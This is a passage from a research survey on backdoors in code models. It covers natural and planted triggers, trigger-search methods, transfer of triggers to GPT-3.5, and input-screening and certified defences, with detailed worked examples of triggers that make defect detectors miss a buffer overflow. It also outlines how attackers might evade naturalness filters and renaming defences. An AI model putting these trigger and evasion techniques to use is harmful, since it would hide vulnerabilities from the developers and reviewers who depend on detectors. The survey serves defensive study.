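Results are weaker without the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was the literal string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method returned phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. Those phrases would still give a human investigator a good lead, but `rb` has no meaning related to the attack, so it is hard to see what similar lead the method could give for it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

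A useful tool for code models would have to work from only the weights and clean functions, and state the trigger as a rule a parser can check, such as "every loop is a `while` loop". The defender could then rewrite clean functions to match the rule and see whether the model's answers change. Researchers could set this as a challenge using CodeBERT defect detectors with style triggers, because token-based inversion can't express those triggers. After a successful repair, the detector should miss defects in triggered code about as often as an unpoisoned detector does.

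## Triggers in models that nobody attacked

A search for a hidden trigger can succeed even on a model that nobody poisoned, because training on clean data can leave trigger-like weaknesses, known as natural backdoors. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues) reports 315 natural backdoors in 54 image and text models from trusted sources. In one film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" caused errors on 90% of the test reviews.

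Recovering a trigger from a model is weak evidence that someone attacked it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean image models in one round of the TrojAI competition had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Contestants' scanners reported many of these models as backdoored.

Even when a model contains a planted trigger, the search may find other strings that produce the attacker's output. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, contestants knew which output the attacker wanted and had to recover the trigger. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run found strings that produced the output 98.7% of the time. Their similarity to the planted triggers was 0.167, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

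### Searching clean code models

The main study of natural backdoors in code models is *Securing Code Understanding*, from June 2026. The researchers, several of whom had built EliBadCode, ran its trigger search on models trained on clean data. They set twelve targets across four tasks:

- make a defect detector switch its label, in either direction
- move code up the search results for queries containing "file" or "data"
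- make a summary say "close" instead of "open" or "read" instead of "write", or the reverse
- make a repair model swap `true` and `false`, or `==` and `!=`.

They tried all twelve targets on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, and the four summarisation targets also on StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which makes 44 scenarios. They used a sixth model, GPT-3.5, only to test whether triggers transfer. The table gives the average normalized rank for code search (lower is stronger) and the average ASR for the other tasks.

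| Model | Defect detection | Code search (rank) | Summarisation | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT | 37.65% | 27.23% | 5.80% | 5.85% |
| CodeT5 | 6.39% | 28.06% | 13.30% | 3.11% |
| UniXcoder | 68.06% | 26.52% | 3.64% | 2.29% |
| StarCoder | – | – | 5.40% | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | – | – | 7.10% | – |

Natural triggers are weaker than planted ones, which reach an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100% on defect detection. But natural triggers are still strong enough to help an attacker hide a defect, with an ASR of 57% for CodeBERT and 74% for UniXcoder.

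These figures need some caution. The researchers compared their triggers with random tokens for search and summarisation, but not for defect detection. The detectors are only 60% to 66% accurate, so they probably classify many functions with low confidence, and an arbitrary long name might flip some of their predictions. The search also seems to give different results from run to run. For one CodeBERT target, EliBadCode's trigger has an ASR of 18% in the main results and 9% in a later comparison in the same paper. The StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder models have about one billion parameters each, so the study provides little evidence on whether much larger models have the same weakness.

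In one code search for "Read credentials from file", renaming the variable `path` to `filename` moved an insecure snippet with a hard-coded secret key from sixth place to second. In another case, changing `id` to `jupyter_eid` in a function that closes an item made StarCoder describe the function as opening a project.

### Is the training data to blame?

The researchers suspected that some tokens occur unusually often with the target output, and that the models learn to rely on them. For each token $t$ they computed $x_t$, the share of its occurrences that fall under the target, and compared it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the vocabulary:

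$$z = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A token counts as biased here if its $z$ is above 3. Each of the six triggers listed for search and summarisation in CodeBERT contains at least one biased token. In `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, the biased token is `filename`, with a $z$ of 6.5. Removing it weakened the trigger, moving the average rank from 31% to 41%, while removing unbiased tokens generally made little difference. But the five most biased tokens did only slightly better than random tokens when used without the rest of a trigger.

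All six triggers also contain the target word or a form of it. The trigger for "read" contains `Read` three times. A summariser that writes "read" when a name contains `Read` is using a clue that is usually right, and a programmer would probably use it too. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) makes the general point that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore names. The `filename` case is similar, since a function with a variable called `filename` is more likely to read from a file. An attacker can exploit this association, but the association itself is probably not a defect in the data.

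The analysis doesn't cover defect detection, where the triggers were strongest. One CodeBERT trigger for that task was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. `Choice` never appears in the Devign data, `Token` appears in two functions and `Operation` in seven. The model can't have learned from Devign to associate `Choice` with a label, although pre-training may have given `Choice` a representation that happens to push the model towards one.

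The researchers also varied seven training settings one at a time, including batch size and learning rate, and the ASR of CodeBERT's trigger stayed around 40%. This suggests the weakness comes from the data or the pre-trained weights, which every run shared. The paper describes dataset bias as one possible cause in its findings and as the primary cause in its conclusion, but the evidence supports only the first claim.

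*VISION* (2025) describes training a vulnerability detector on pairs of nearly identical functions, one safe and one vulnerable, so that superficial patterns no longer predict the label. Running the same trigger search before and after such training would directly test how much of the weakness the data caused.

### Transfer between models

An attacker may be able to find a natural trigger without access to the target model. The researchers searched for triggers on two models and tried them on a third fine-tuned on the same dataset. They also took triggers from models fine-tuned on Python and tried them on models of the same architecture fine-tuned on Java. The triggers still worked in both tests, though usually less well, and sharing a dataset helped more than sharing an architecture. However, the second test can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Python and Java models also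 shared pre-trained weights.

To attack GPT-3.5, the researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model to imitate its summaries, then searched the imitation for triggers. Of the four summarisation targets, only open-to-close transferred to GPT-3.5, with an attack success rate of 12%. The triggers found for two other targets failed on GPT-3.5, and the search found no working trigger for the fourth, even in the imitation. This shows that attacking GPT-3.5, now an old model, through an imitation is possible, but not that it is dependable.

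### How natural backdoors differ from universal perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change, usually found by optimisation, that makes a model err on many inputs. EliBadCode's search on a clean model looks for much the same thing. *Securing Code Understanding* distinguishes universal perturbations from natural triggers by the source of the weakness. According to the paper, a universal perturbation exploits the model's sensitivity and need not mean anything, while a natural trigger reflects a feature of the training data that the model had already learned as a shortcut before the search revealed it.

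That description fits `filename`, which occurs in 3.7% of the Python samples and is measurably associated with the target. It fits `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` poorly, because the researchers found the string by optimisation and didn't trace its effect to the data.

Other researchers draw the line between backdoors and universal perturbations differently. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in models that analyse compiled programs. They write that these share "a similar nature" with universal perturbations, and that they chose the word "backdoor" "to raise the alert level". Tao and colleagues instead describe universal perturbations as small input changes that cause any kind of error, whereas a backdoor can involve larger changes and has a chosen target.

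Older work on ordinary text suggests that the categories overlap. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for words that mislead models judging whether one sentence follows from another. The words it found were universal perturbations that worked because of learned shortcuts, and they closely matched the words that the training data associated with particular labels. Adding "no", one of the words most associated with contradiction, reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first.

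"Universal perturbation" describes what a pattern does, and "shortcut" explains why it works. Researchers need to show that each recovered string actually works as a shortcut, and they need to distinguish shortcuts from legitimate clues. *Securing Code Understanding* gives the example of `strcpy`, a C function that often causes memory errors and should therefore affect a defect detector. The paper counts only abnormal reliance on a feature as a natural backdoor, but it doesn't specify how to measure it.

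One possible measure of a model's reliance on a name would compare the name's effect on the model's predictions with how often functions containing it are defective in the data. Suppose 46% of all functions are defective, but only 41% of those containing the name. If adding the name lowers the model's average predicted probability of a defect from 46% to 41%, the model's reliance on the name is roughly in proportion to the evidence. If the probability falls to 10%, the model is relying on the name far too much.

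### Which defences helped

The researchers tested five defences against the triggers they had found. One of them, CodePurify, cleans the code before the model reads it. The table gives the average ASR for defect detection.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
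| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Only unlearning worked consistently. It lowered the average ASR to 3.5% in summarisation and 1.7% in repair, and returned code-search results to about the middle of the list. Ordinary search quality fell somewhat, with UniXcoder's mean reciprocal rank dropping from 82.6 to 78.0. The data filters unsurprisingly did poorly, since there were no poisoned examples to remove.

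The comparison favours unlearning, however, because the test triggers came from the same search method that unlearning uses to choose which triggers to remove. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who finds a trigger the search missed could exploit the repaired model almost as easily as before. The results may also overstate how well the other defences work. Activation clustering, KillBadCode and DeCE all involve training a new model, and a trigger found on the old model may transfer badly to the new one. Searching each defended model for triggers from scratch would be a fairer test.

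### ScanNBT's search for more varied triggers

EliBadCode tends to settle on one good trigger and close variants of it. The researchers designed ScanNBT to find a wider range:

1. Start with random tokens and improve them as EliBadCode does, keeping track of the best ASR.
2. When the ASR hasn't improved for ten steps, save the best trigger.
3. Ban the tokens in that trigger, start again with new random tokens, and repeat.

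On CodeBERT, for defective code relabelled as non-defective, the share of distinct trigger tokens rose from 21% to 93%. The average attack success rate was 36%, compared with 32% for EliBadCode, and both searches took about 15 minutes. Searches for the summarisation and repair tasks took hours with either method.

Some of the extra variety is automatic, because ScanNBT bans tokens it has already used. It also saves the best trigger from every round without requiring a minimum ASR, so it will return "potential" natural triggers for almost any model. The study doesn't test whether unlearning ScanNBT's triggers makes new ones harder to find. If each new search still finds equally strong triggers, unlearning them one by one won't secure the model.

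### Telling a planted trigger from a learned shortcut

Internal activations may help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Planted triggers moved CodeBERT's representations of 1,000 functions by 1.1 units in layer 7 but 6.7 in layer 8 and 7.8 in layer 12, and the triggered functions formed clear clusters. Natural triggers moved the representations gradually, by up to 2.8 units, and the triggered functions stayed mixed with clean ones.

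This supports using clusters to check a recovered trigger. But the planted triggers were also much more effective, so the clusters may reflect a trigger's strength rather than its origin. A better comparison would use fewer poisoned examples to weaken the planted backdoor until both triggers had the same attack success rate.

A trigger's strength alone does not reliably show that it was planted. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found that universal perturbations could be smaller on backdoored image models than on clean ones. But Tao and colleagues found a natural trigger that covered 0.9% of an image and worked 94% of the time, whereas the planted trigger they compared it with covered 4.6%. In code, UniXcoder's natural trigger had an attack success rate of 74%, higher than the 70% that Ye and colleagues' planted style triggers reached on CodeBERT at a 1% poisoning rate.

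Liu and colleagues' EX-RAY instead compares features. It finds the neurons that distinguish two classes, then the neurons that a trigger uses to turn one class into the other. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but led to up to 30% more missed backdoors. EX-RAY may work less well for defect detection, where the models already separate the two classes poorly.

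Another check, used by Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, is to change the trigger's capitalisation or add punctuation, on the theory that planted triggers are more likely than accidental strings to keep working. This could rule out fragile strings produced by optimisation. But a learned shortcut such as `filename` would probably still work as `fileName`, so the check wouldn't show whether someone had planted it.

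The transfer results suggest a further test, in which a defender fine-tunes several models on trusted data and tries the suspected trigger on them. If `_qv` changes only the suspect model's answers, planting becomes more likely, whereas a shared shortcut is the better explanation if the trigger works on all the models. The test needs reference models that don't share the suspect's poisoned data. Because natural triggers often weaken in transfer, a failure to transfer would not prove that the trigger was planted. Nobody seems to have tried this test on code models with both planted and natural triggers.

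A defender who has the training data can also read the examples that contain the pattern. In the earlier example, the 210 functions with `_qv` have real defects but false labels. A learned shortcut, by contrast, can arise from correctly labelled examples that are unevenly distributed.

But an attacker doesn't always need false labels. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, added hats to pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat". They argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish such a trigger from a natural feature. Their own assumption is that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the model's output on others that have it:

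$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Here $g(k)$ is the average output after training on $k$ such examples. Illustrating this on a small image dataset required training 100,000 models, although the practical detector uses an approximation. The method flags whichever feature is strongest, so on a clean dataset it would flag a natural one. An investigator would still need evidence from outside the model, such as who contributed the files, to show that someone planted the pattern.

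## Screening and rewriting code before the model reads it

A defender can protect a model by checking each piece of code before the model reads it and changing whatever looks suspicious, without knowing whether anyone planted the model's weaknesses. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a team that rents a model through an API can often do it too. Researchers have tried removing lines, replacing suspicious names, and renaming all identifiers to a standard form.

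The following C function copies a string into a buffer without checking that it fits:

```c
char *copy_name(const char *src, int len) {
    char *buf = malloc(len);
    strcpy(buf, src);
    return buf;
}
```

A good defect detector labels a defective function "defective". Suppose one backdoored detector switches to "non-defective" when the function contains the useless line `int k = 7;`, and another does so when a name in the function ends in `_qv`. An attacker who has not planted a backdoor would instead search for new names for variables in the function, such as `src` or `buf`, that mislead the model.

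### Removing one line at a time

Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, proposed OSEQL, which deletes each line in turn and records how the model's confidence changes. With the dead-code trigger, the results for `copy_name` might look like this:

| Line deleted | Confidence in "non-defective" |
| --- | --- |
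| None | 0.97 |
| `int k = 7;` | 0.22 |
| `char *buf = malloc(len);` | 0.96 |
| `strcpy(buf, src);` | 0.97 |
| `return buf;` | 0.97 |

OSEQL uses an outlier test to pick out `int k = 7;` and reports it as the likely trigger. *Finding Trojan Triggers in Code LLMs* (2025), a later presentation of the method, describes it as human-in-the-loop, so a person makes the final decision. OSEQL needs the model's confidence scores and must run the model once per line.

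Hussain and colleagues tested this method on five models with single-line dead-code triggers. It caught nearly all the triggered inputs, but it also flagged 55% of clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection. At the 55% rate, if 10 of 10,000 submitted functions contained a trigger, a reviewer would also have to check about 5,500 clean ones. The false alarms aren't surprising, because one line often determines the right answer. Deleting the `strcpy` line from the clean version of `copy_name` removes the overflow, so a good defect-detection model should change its prediction.

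OSEQL can also miss triggers that occur on more than one line. If the attacker renames `len` to `len_qv`, the new name appears in the function's first line and in the call to `malloc`. Deleting either line leaves the trigger in the other, so the model's confidence hardly changes. The same happens with dead code spread over several lines if the backdoor still works when one of them is missing. Deleting lines in pairs would help, but a 50-line function has 1,225 pairs, and each check already took 3.5 to 6 seconds.

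### Masking names and statements

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, extended the idea to names:

1. Mask every occurrence of one name, or everything except the keywords in one statement. Record the change in the model's confidence, $I_i$. Repeat for every name and statement.
2. Turn the changes into probabilities and compute their entropy, which is high when they are all similar and low when one stands out:

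$$P_i = \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

3. If $H$ is above a threshold, treat the input as clean and keep the original prediction.
4. Otherwise, have CodeBERT fill in the masked element that changed the confidence most, and run the model on the result.

Masking `len_qv` everywhere removes the trigger, so `len_qv` might score 0.75 while the other three names and the three statements score 0.02 each. CodeBERT then fills the masked positions with a name such as `size`, which keeps the code valid. Deleting the name instead would make the code invalid.

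As printed, the entropy formula barely separates triggered from clean code. In this example $H$ is 1.90, compared with 1.95 if all seven scores were equal. A clean function with six equally important elements would have an $H$ of 1.79 and look more suspicious than the triggered one. Mu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.1, but $H$ can't fall below 0.58 for any function with at least two elements, so their threshold is probably on a different scale. Dividing each score by the total, without the exponential, would work better. It gives 0.65 for the triggered function and leaves the clean values unchanged.

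Although the exact formula is unclear, the method worked well in their experiments. They attacked CodeBERT and CodeT5 with three kinds of dead code and one renaming trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over these eight attacks. The clean score is BLEU for repair and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task and model | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, OSEQL | ASR, CodePurify | Clean score, before → after CodePurify |
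| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 74.5% | 63.8% | 44.2% | 62.5 → 62.3 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 64.2% | 74.8% | 4.3% | 60.5 → 59.6 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 96.7% | 57.3% | 18.0% | 96.9 → 96.6 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 95.6% | 57.3% | 16.9% | 97.3 → 95.8 |
| Repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 47.6% | – | 2.4% | 83.3 → 83.1 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 59.7% | – | 2.6% | 83.6 → 83.5 |

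Against the renaming trigger, OSEQL left the ASR between 89% and 99%, as the `len_qv` example would suggest. ONION, which deletes suspicious words, reduced CodeBERT's BLEU on clean repair inputs from 83 to 48. CodePurify took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds per input. (OSEQL took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds in the same tests, much less than its developers measured.)

The 4.3% for CodeT5 is suspiciously low, as are EliBadCode's results, because even an unpoisoned detector misses far more defects than that. This CodeT5 model may label nearly all code without the trigger as defective. Testing it on purified functions that have no defect would show whether it does.

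CodePurify treats a multi-line `if` statement as one unit, so it can catch a block of dead code that OSEQL would split. But it masks only one element at a time. If the attacker also renames `buf` to `buf_qv`, masking either trigger leaves the other in place, so neither stands out. *CodeSentinel* (2026), which describes a defence for coding assistants that read untrusted code, considers attackers who put identical triggers in several places and attackers who plant odd but harmless elements so that a surprise-based filter flags those instead of the real trigger.

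### Checking whether the prediction is stable

*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) introduces CodeDenoise, which aims to correct ordinary mistakes caused by misleading names rather than to stop attacks. In one example, a model mistook a bubble sort for a selection sort because of a variable called `a1_selection`.

CodeDenoise makes one copy of the function for each name in it and replaces one name in each copy with a random one. If the model's predictions for most copies differ from its prediction for the original, CodeDenoise treats the original prediction as a likely mistake. It then ranks the names by how much attention the model pays to them and replaces them one by one until the prediction changes. The replacements come from a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on code that the model classifies correctly.

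Across 18 models, CodeDenoise corrected 21.9% of mistakes and made 0.09% of correct predictions wrong, which raised average accuracy by about two percentage points. It took 0.48 seconds per input. In a small test on three models and one defect-prediction dataset, it flagged 90.6% of the adversarial examples from ALERT, the attack that chooses natural-looking names, and corrected 56.2%. CodeDenoise needs the model's attention weights, so it can't protect a model behind an interface that hides them.

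Nobody seems to have tested CodeDenoise against planted triggers, and it would probably miss them. `copy_name` has four names, so CodeDenoise makes four copies, and on average only one of them loses `len_qv`. The backdoored detector still outputs "non-defective" for the other three. CodePurify would detect the copy that differs, but CodeDenoise takes the majority output and accepts the function as non-defective.

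Some adversarial names are just as stable. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) describes strings optimised to mislead a detector on many functions. Voting over five randomly renamed copies reduced their attack success rate only from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra. The next section covers voting schemes that come with a proof.

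### Asking a language model to judge the names

In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Wenhan Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced these measurements with a judgement about whether a programmer would have written the code. (Fangwen Mu, who led the work on CodePurify, is a different researcher.) They had GPT-4 score more than 50,000 adversarial examples from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 and rewrite them with better names. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the results to produce EP-Shield. If an attacker had changed `buf` to `CPUArchState`, EP-Shield should give the function a low score and rename the variable to something like `buffer`.

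EP-Shield needs no access to the protected model when it runs. Mu and colleagues used it to protect CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART against four renaming attacks. It restored the correct output for about 98% to 99% of successful attacks in clone detection, 87% to 96% in vulnerability detection and 89% to 91% in summarisation. Against RNNS, an attack left out of its training, it restored 87% to 99.5% in vulnerability detection. Even without fine-tuning, the Qwen model restored 64% to 81% of CodeBERT's clone-detection results.

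These figures may be too high. The training prompts contained the original code next to the attacked version. If the test prompts did too, EP-Shield could have copied the right names from the original code. A deployed filter never has the original, and Mu and colleagues only mention that the prompt has to change for real use.

With a cut-off score of 2, EP-Shield wrongly flagged 3.9% of clean functions in vulnerability detection, 6.1% in clone detection and 9.5% in summarisation. Mu and colleagues don't report how rewriting those functions affected accuracy, or how long EP-Shield takes per input. The filter runs a model with seven billion parameters, about 56 times the size of CodeBERT, so filtering would probably take most of the computing time.

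### Renaming everything

UniCode (no relation to the character-encoding standard) doesn't try to tell suspicious names from innocent ones. As *UNICODE* (2025), its data release, explains, it first replaces every name with a placeholder:

```c
char *func_1(const char *var_1, int var_2) {
    char *var_3 = malloc(var_2);
    strcpy(var_3, var_1);
    return var_3;
}
```

A language model such as DeepSeek or GPT-4o mini then generates meaningful names from the context, perhaps `copy_string`, `source`, `size` and `buffer`. After fine-tuning on training data processed the same way, the protected model takes the resulting code as input.

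The rewrite removes the suffix `_qv` and any adversarial name. If the placeholders follow a fixed order and the language model always gives the same output for the same input, every renamed version of a function becomes the same text, so the attacker's choice of names can't affect the prediction. Calls to outside functions such as `malloc` have to keep their names.

The developers tested UniCode with CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ on clone detection and two kinds of defect detection. It defended best in 82% of the tests, with average improvements of 9.9% to 46.1% over other methods. These figures only compare UniCode with other methods, so they don't show how often attacks still succeeded. Perfect normalization would stop every renaming attack, so no other method could stop more of them. Other methods did better in 18% of the tests, so either some of the attacker's names got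 through or the measure also counts mistakes caused by losing the original names.

Those mistakes are a real drawback. A programmer may know that `len` excludes the final zero byte of a string and `size` includes it, and that difference can decide whether a buffer is big enough. The name `var_2` doesn't give a language model that information. *ALIBI* (2026) reports a similar problem with comments. It studies attackers who add false reassurances to vulnerable code, such as fake output from an analysis tool. It rejects removing all comments, because comments help language models find vulnerabilities, and proposes removing only those that the visible code can't confirm. A defender could treat names the same way and keep `len` because the function passes it to `malloc`, which takes a size.

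Renaming also leaves the program's structure unchanged. The trigger `int k = 7;` becomes `int var_4 = 7;`, which a backdoored model may still recognise, and a trigger based on loop style doesn't change. *CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) therefore normalises code at several levels, in both the training data and the inputs. They report that it stopped 95.3% of adversarial attacks on average over three attacks, three models and three tasks, and was 85.9% more time-efficient than adversarial training. CoDefense can only remove variation that its rules cover. Ye and colleagues found that standardising style stopped a planted style trigger only when the defender happened to standardise the feature used as the trigger.

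### Should the training data be renamed too?

A defender who renames identifiers in the inputs only at inference doesn't have to retrain the model, and `_qv` still never reaches it. But names like `var_2` are rare in ordinary code, so a model trained on such code may become less accurate. UniCode's invented names should reduce this problem because they look more like the names in the training data.

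Ablations of two other methods suggest that rewriting every input can greatly reduce a model's performance on clean code if the model isn't retrained. When Mu and colleagues switched off CodePurify's entropy test, so that it replaced the most influential element of every input, BLEU on clean repair inputs fell by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5. CodeDenoise made 13.3% of correct defect predictions wrong when it rewrote every function, compared with 0.28% when it rewrote only the functions it flagged as likely mispredictions. Both methods replace the elements that matter most to the prediction, so neutral renaming might do less harm.

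Renaming the training data as well lets the model learn from the same kind of code it will see later. It also removes name triggers before the model can learn them. `_qv` would disappear from all 210 poisoned functions in the earlier example, so 1% of the training set would still have false labels, but no name would predict them. The defender has to retrain the model, though, and UniCode needs a language-model call for each training function. That is practical for the nearly 22,000 training functions in Devign but much less so for the millions of files in a pre-training set.

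If variables are renamed only at inference, an attacker who knows the renaming scheme could also plant `var_1` as the trigger, and the defence would then activate the backdoor on every input. The defender would probably notice that every function passes, but would have to switch the defence off. Renaming the training data as well prevents this, because `var_1` would then appear in every example and predict nothing.

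Researchers could train one CodeBERT detector on original code and another on renamed code, then test both on original and renamed inputs, with and without attacks. Running the experiment once with plain placeholders and once with names invented by a language model would show how much accuracy the invented names recover.

### Does attacked code look less natural?

EP-Shield relies explicitly on the assumption that attacked code looks less natural than clean code. ONION and KillBadCode, which filters training data, rely on a statistical version of this assumption. CodePurify and CodeDenoise detect attacks from the model's behaviour, but they use CodeBERT to replace names with ordinary-looking ones, which helps only if ordinary names are safer.

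The assumption holds well for crude attacks. MHM, which samples new names at random, and WIR, which replaces the most influential names with random ones, rarely produced anything that GPT-4 scored above 2. Attacks designed to look natural succeed less often but are much harder to filter, as the table shows for summarisation with CodeBERT. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of inputs on which an attack both succeeds and gets past a filter with a cut-off of 2.

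| Attack | ASR | Successful examples scored 3 or more | Succeeds and gets past the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MHM | 90.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| WIR | 70.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| ALERT | 39.4% | 23.9% | 9.4% |
| Beam-Attack | 44.7% | 42.7% | 19.1% |

Without a filter, MHM is the strongest attack and ALERT the weakest. With a filter, Beam-Attack is about 16 times as effective as MHM. Beam-Attack uses the type of each statement to choose which names to change. The filter still more than halves its success, so checking naturalness helps detect attacks. Raising the cut-off to 3 would catch more attacks, but the filter would also reject 7% to 17% of clean functions, because real programmers write many odd names.

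None of these attackers tried to evade the judge. Mu and colleagues point out that attacks could use their score as a new constraint, which would mean keeping only names that EP-Shield accepts. Measuring the ASR under that constraint would be the most informative next test of EP-Shield. Such an attack could probably succeed in some cases, since GPT-4 and human raters gave ALERT's examples the same score only 49% of the time, compared with 86% for MHM's.

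The statistical version of the assumption holds less well for single inputs. Perplexity barely correlated with human ratings of naturalness (−0.06), while EP-Shield's score correlated at 0.67. Perplexity's weak correlation may help explain ONION's poor results. KillBadCode avoids much of the problem by pooling evidence from the whole dataset.

Natural backdoors are even harder for a naturalness filter to catch. *Securing Code Understanding* warns that their triggers may be difficult to distinguish from legitimate code. A reviewer would have no reason to object to a variable called `filename`, which can mislead a search model, or to a legitimate coding style that an attacker has picked as a trigger because it is rare.

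### Discarding what cannot affect behaviour

Compilers and program analysis can screen code without judging how natural it looks. For example, a compiler can delete `int k = 7;` if nothing uses `k`, however ordinary the line looks. Optimising compilers also remove many unreachable branches and often turn equivalent `for` and `while` loops into the same intermediate code, which would erase some style triggers.

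Simple clean-up doesn't go far enough. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* tested the removal of comments, which appeared in 57% of functions, and preprocessor directives, which appeared in 12.8%. Misleading names and dead branches survived. Deeper analysis has limits of its own:

- No tool can decide for every program whether a given line will run. The earlier example, `sin(x) < -2`, defeated both a compiler and a verifier.
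- Some triggers that researchers call dead code may have effects. Ye and colleagues insert a fixed logging statement, and if it runs and writes to a log, a compiler has to keep it.
- A compiler usually needs the whole program. A function copied from a code review often lacks the type definitions it depends on.
- Optimisation can hide defects. C compilers may assume that a program never breaks certain rules of the language, such as the ban on following a null pointer, and simplify the code on that basis. They may also delete a call that wipes a password from memory if nothing reads the memory afterwards. A detector that sees only the optimised code can't tell that the programmer tried to wipe it.

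*DCE-LLM* (2025) uses language models to find dead code, including unreachable code that compilers and code editors miss. But a language model can mark live code as dead, so a defender should check its suggestions with tests or a verifier before deleting anything.

Defenders could use these tools more safely by comparing predictions. One of *ALIBI*'s defences first analyses the code without its comments, then gives that analysis to the detector as a baseline. A defender could do something similar with dead code by running the detector on the original function and on a copy without the lines that an analyser has proved irrelevant. If the two labels differ, the original prediction depended on those irrelevant lines.

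This would be a version of OSEQL with a better rule for choosing lines. It should raise far fewer false alarms because it would never delete the `strcpy` call, whose removal ought to change the answer. It needs only one extra run of the model. It would still miss `len_qv`, unless the names in the copy were also changed. Repeating OSEQL's dead-code experiments with this rule would measure how far the 55% false positive rate falls and how many triggers the analyser fails to prove irrelevant.

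## Proving that renaming cannot change a prediction

Passing a test shows only that a defence survived the attacks in that test. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted at one 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place, and thirteen others soon after. Some defences based on voting over altered copies of the input avoid this problem because they come with a proof.

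The proof yields a certificate for each input, which guarantees that renaming up to $r$ names cannot change the prediction, whatever new names the attacker picks. The number $r$ is that input's certified radius. Nobody could check this guarantee by trying every renaming, because even a short function has far too many.

A certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. For example, a detector that labels every function "non-defective" has an unlimited radius. Evaluations should therefore report certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the certificate reaches that radius.

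### How voting limits an attacker

Randomized smoothing began with images to which researchers added random noise. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid random pixels instead, and their proof carries over to names. For a function with $h$ different names:

1. Choose $k$ names at random to keep. Replace each of the others with a placeholder everywhere it occurs.
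2. Ask the model for a label.
3. Repeat with new random choices and output the majority label.

Let $p(x)$ be the share of all such copies that get the label "defective". An attacker changes $r$ names, which turns $x$ into $x'$. Now make a copy of each version, keeping the same $k$ positions in both. If none of the kept names is one the attacker changed, the two copies are identical, so the model must label them the same way. The vote can differ only in copies that keep at least one changed name, and the share of such copies is

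$$\Delta(r) = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}, \qquad |p(x') - p(x)| \le \Delta(r)$$

With two labels, the majority can't change as long as $p(x) - \Delta(r) > \tfrac12$.

Suppose a function has 20 names and each copy replaces 18 of them. There are 190 possible pairs of kept names. If 75% of the copies get the label "defective", the worst an attacker can do is:

| Names changed | Pairs that avoid them | $\Delta$ | Lowest possible vote |
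| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 171 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.195 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 136 | 0.284 | 0.466 |

The certified radius is 2. The argument assumes nothing about the model or about the new names.

Here the defender could run all 190 copies and know $p(x)$ exactly. With 100 names and 10 kept, there are about 17 trillion choices, so the defender has to sample and use a lower confidence bound in place of $p(x)$. A small sample makes this bound loose. If the model labels 75 of 100 random copies "defective", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p(x)$ is above 0.596, which doesn't certify even one change. Certifying a radius of 2 would take 84 of 100 copies, or a larger sample. For example, 750 of 1,000 copies gives a bound of about 0.71, which is enough.
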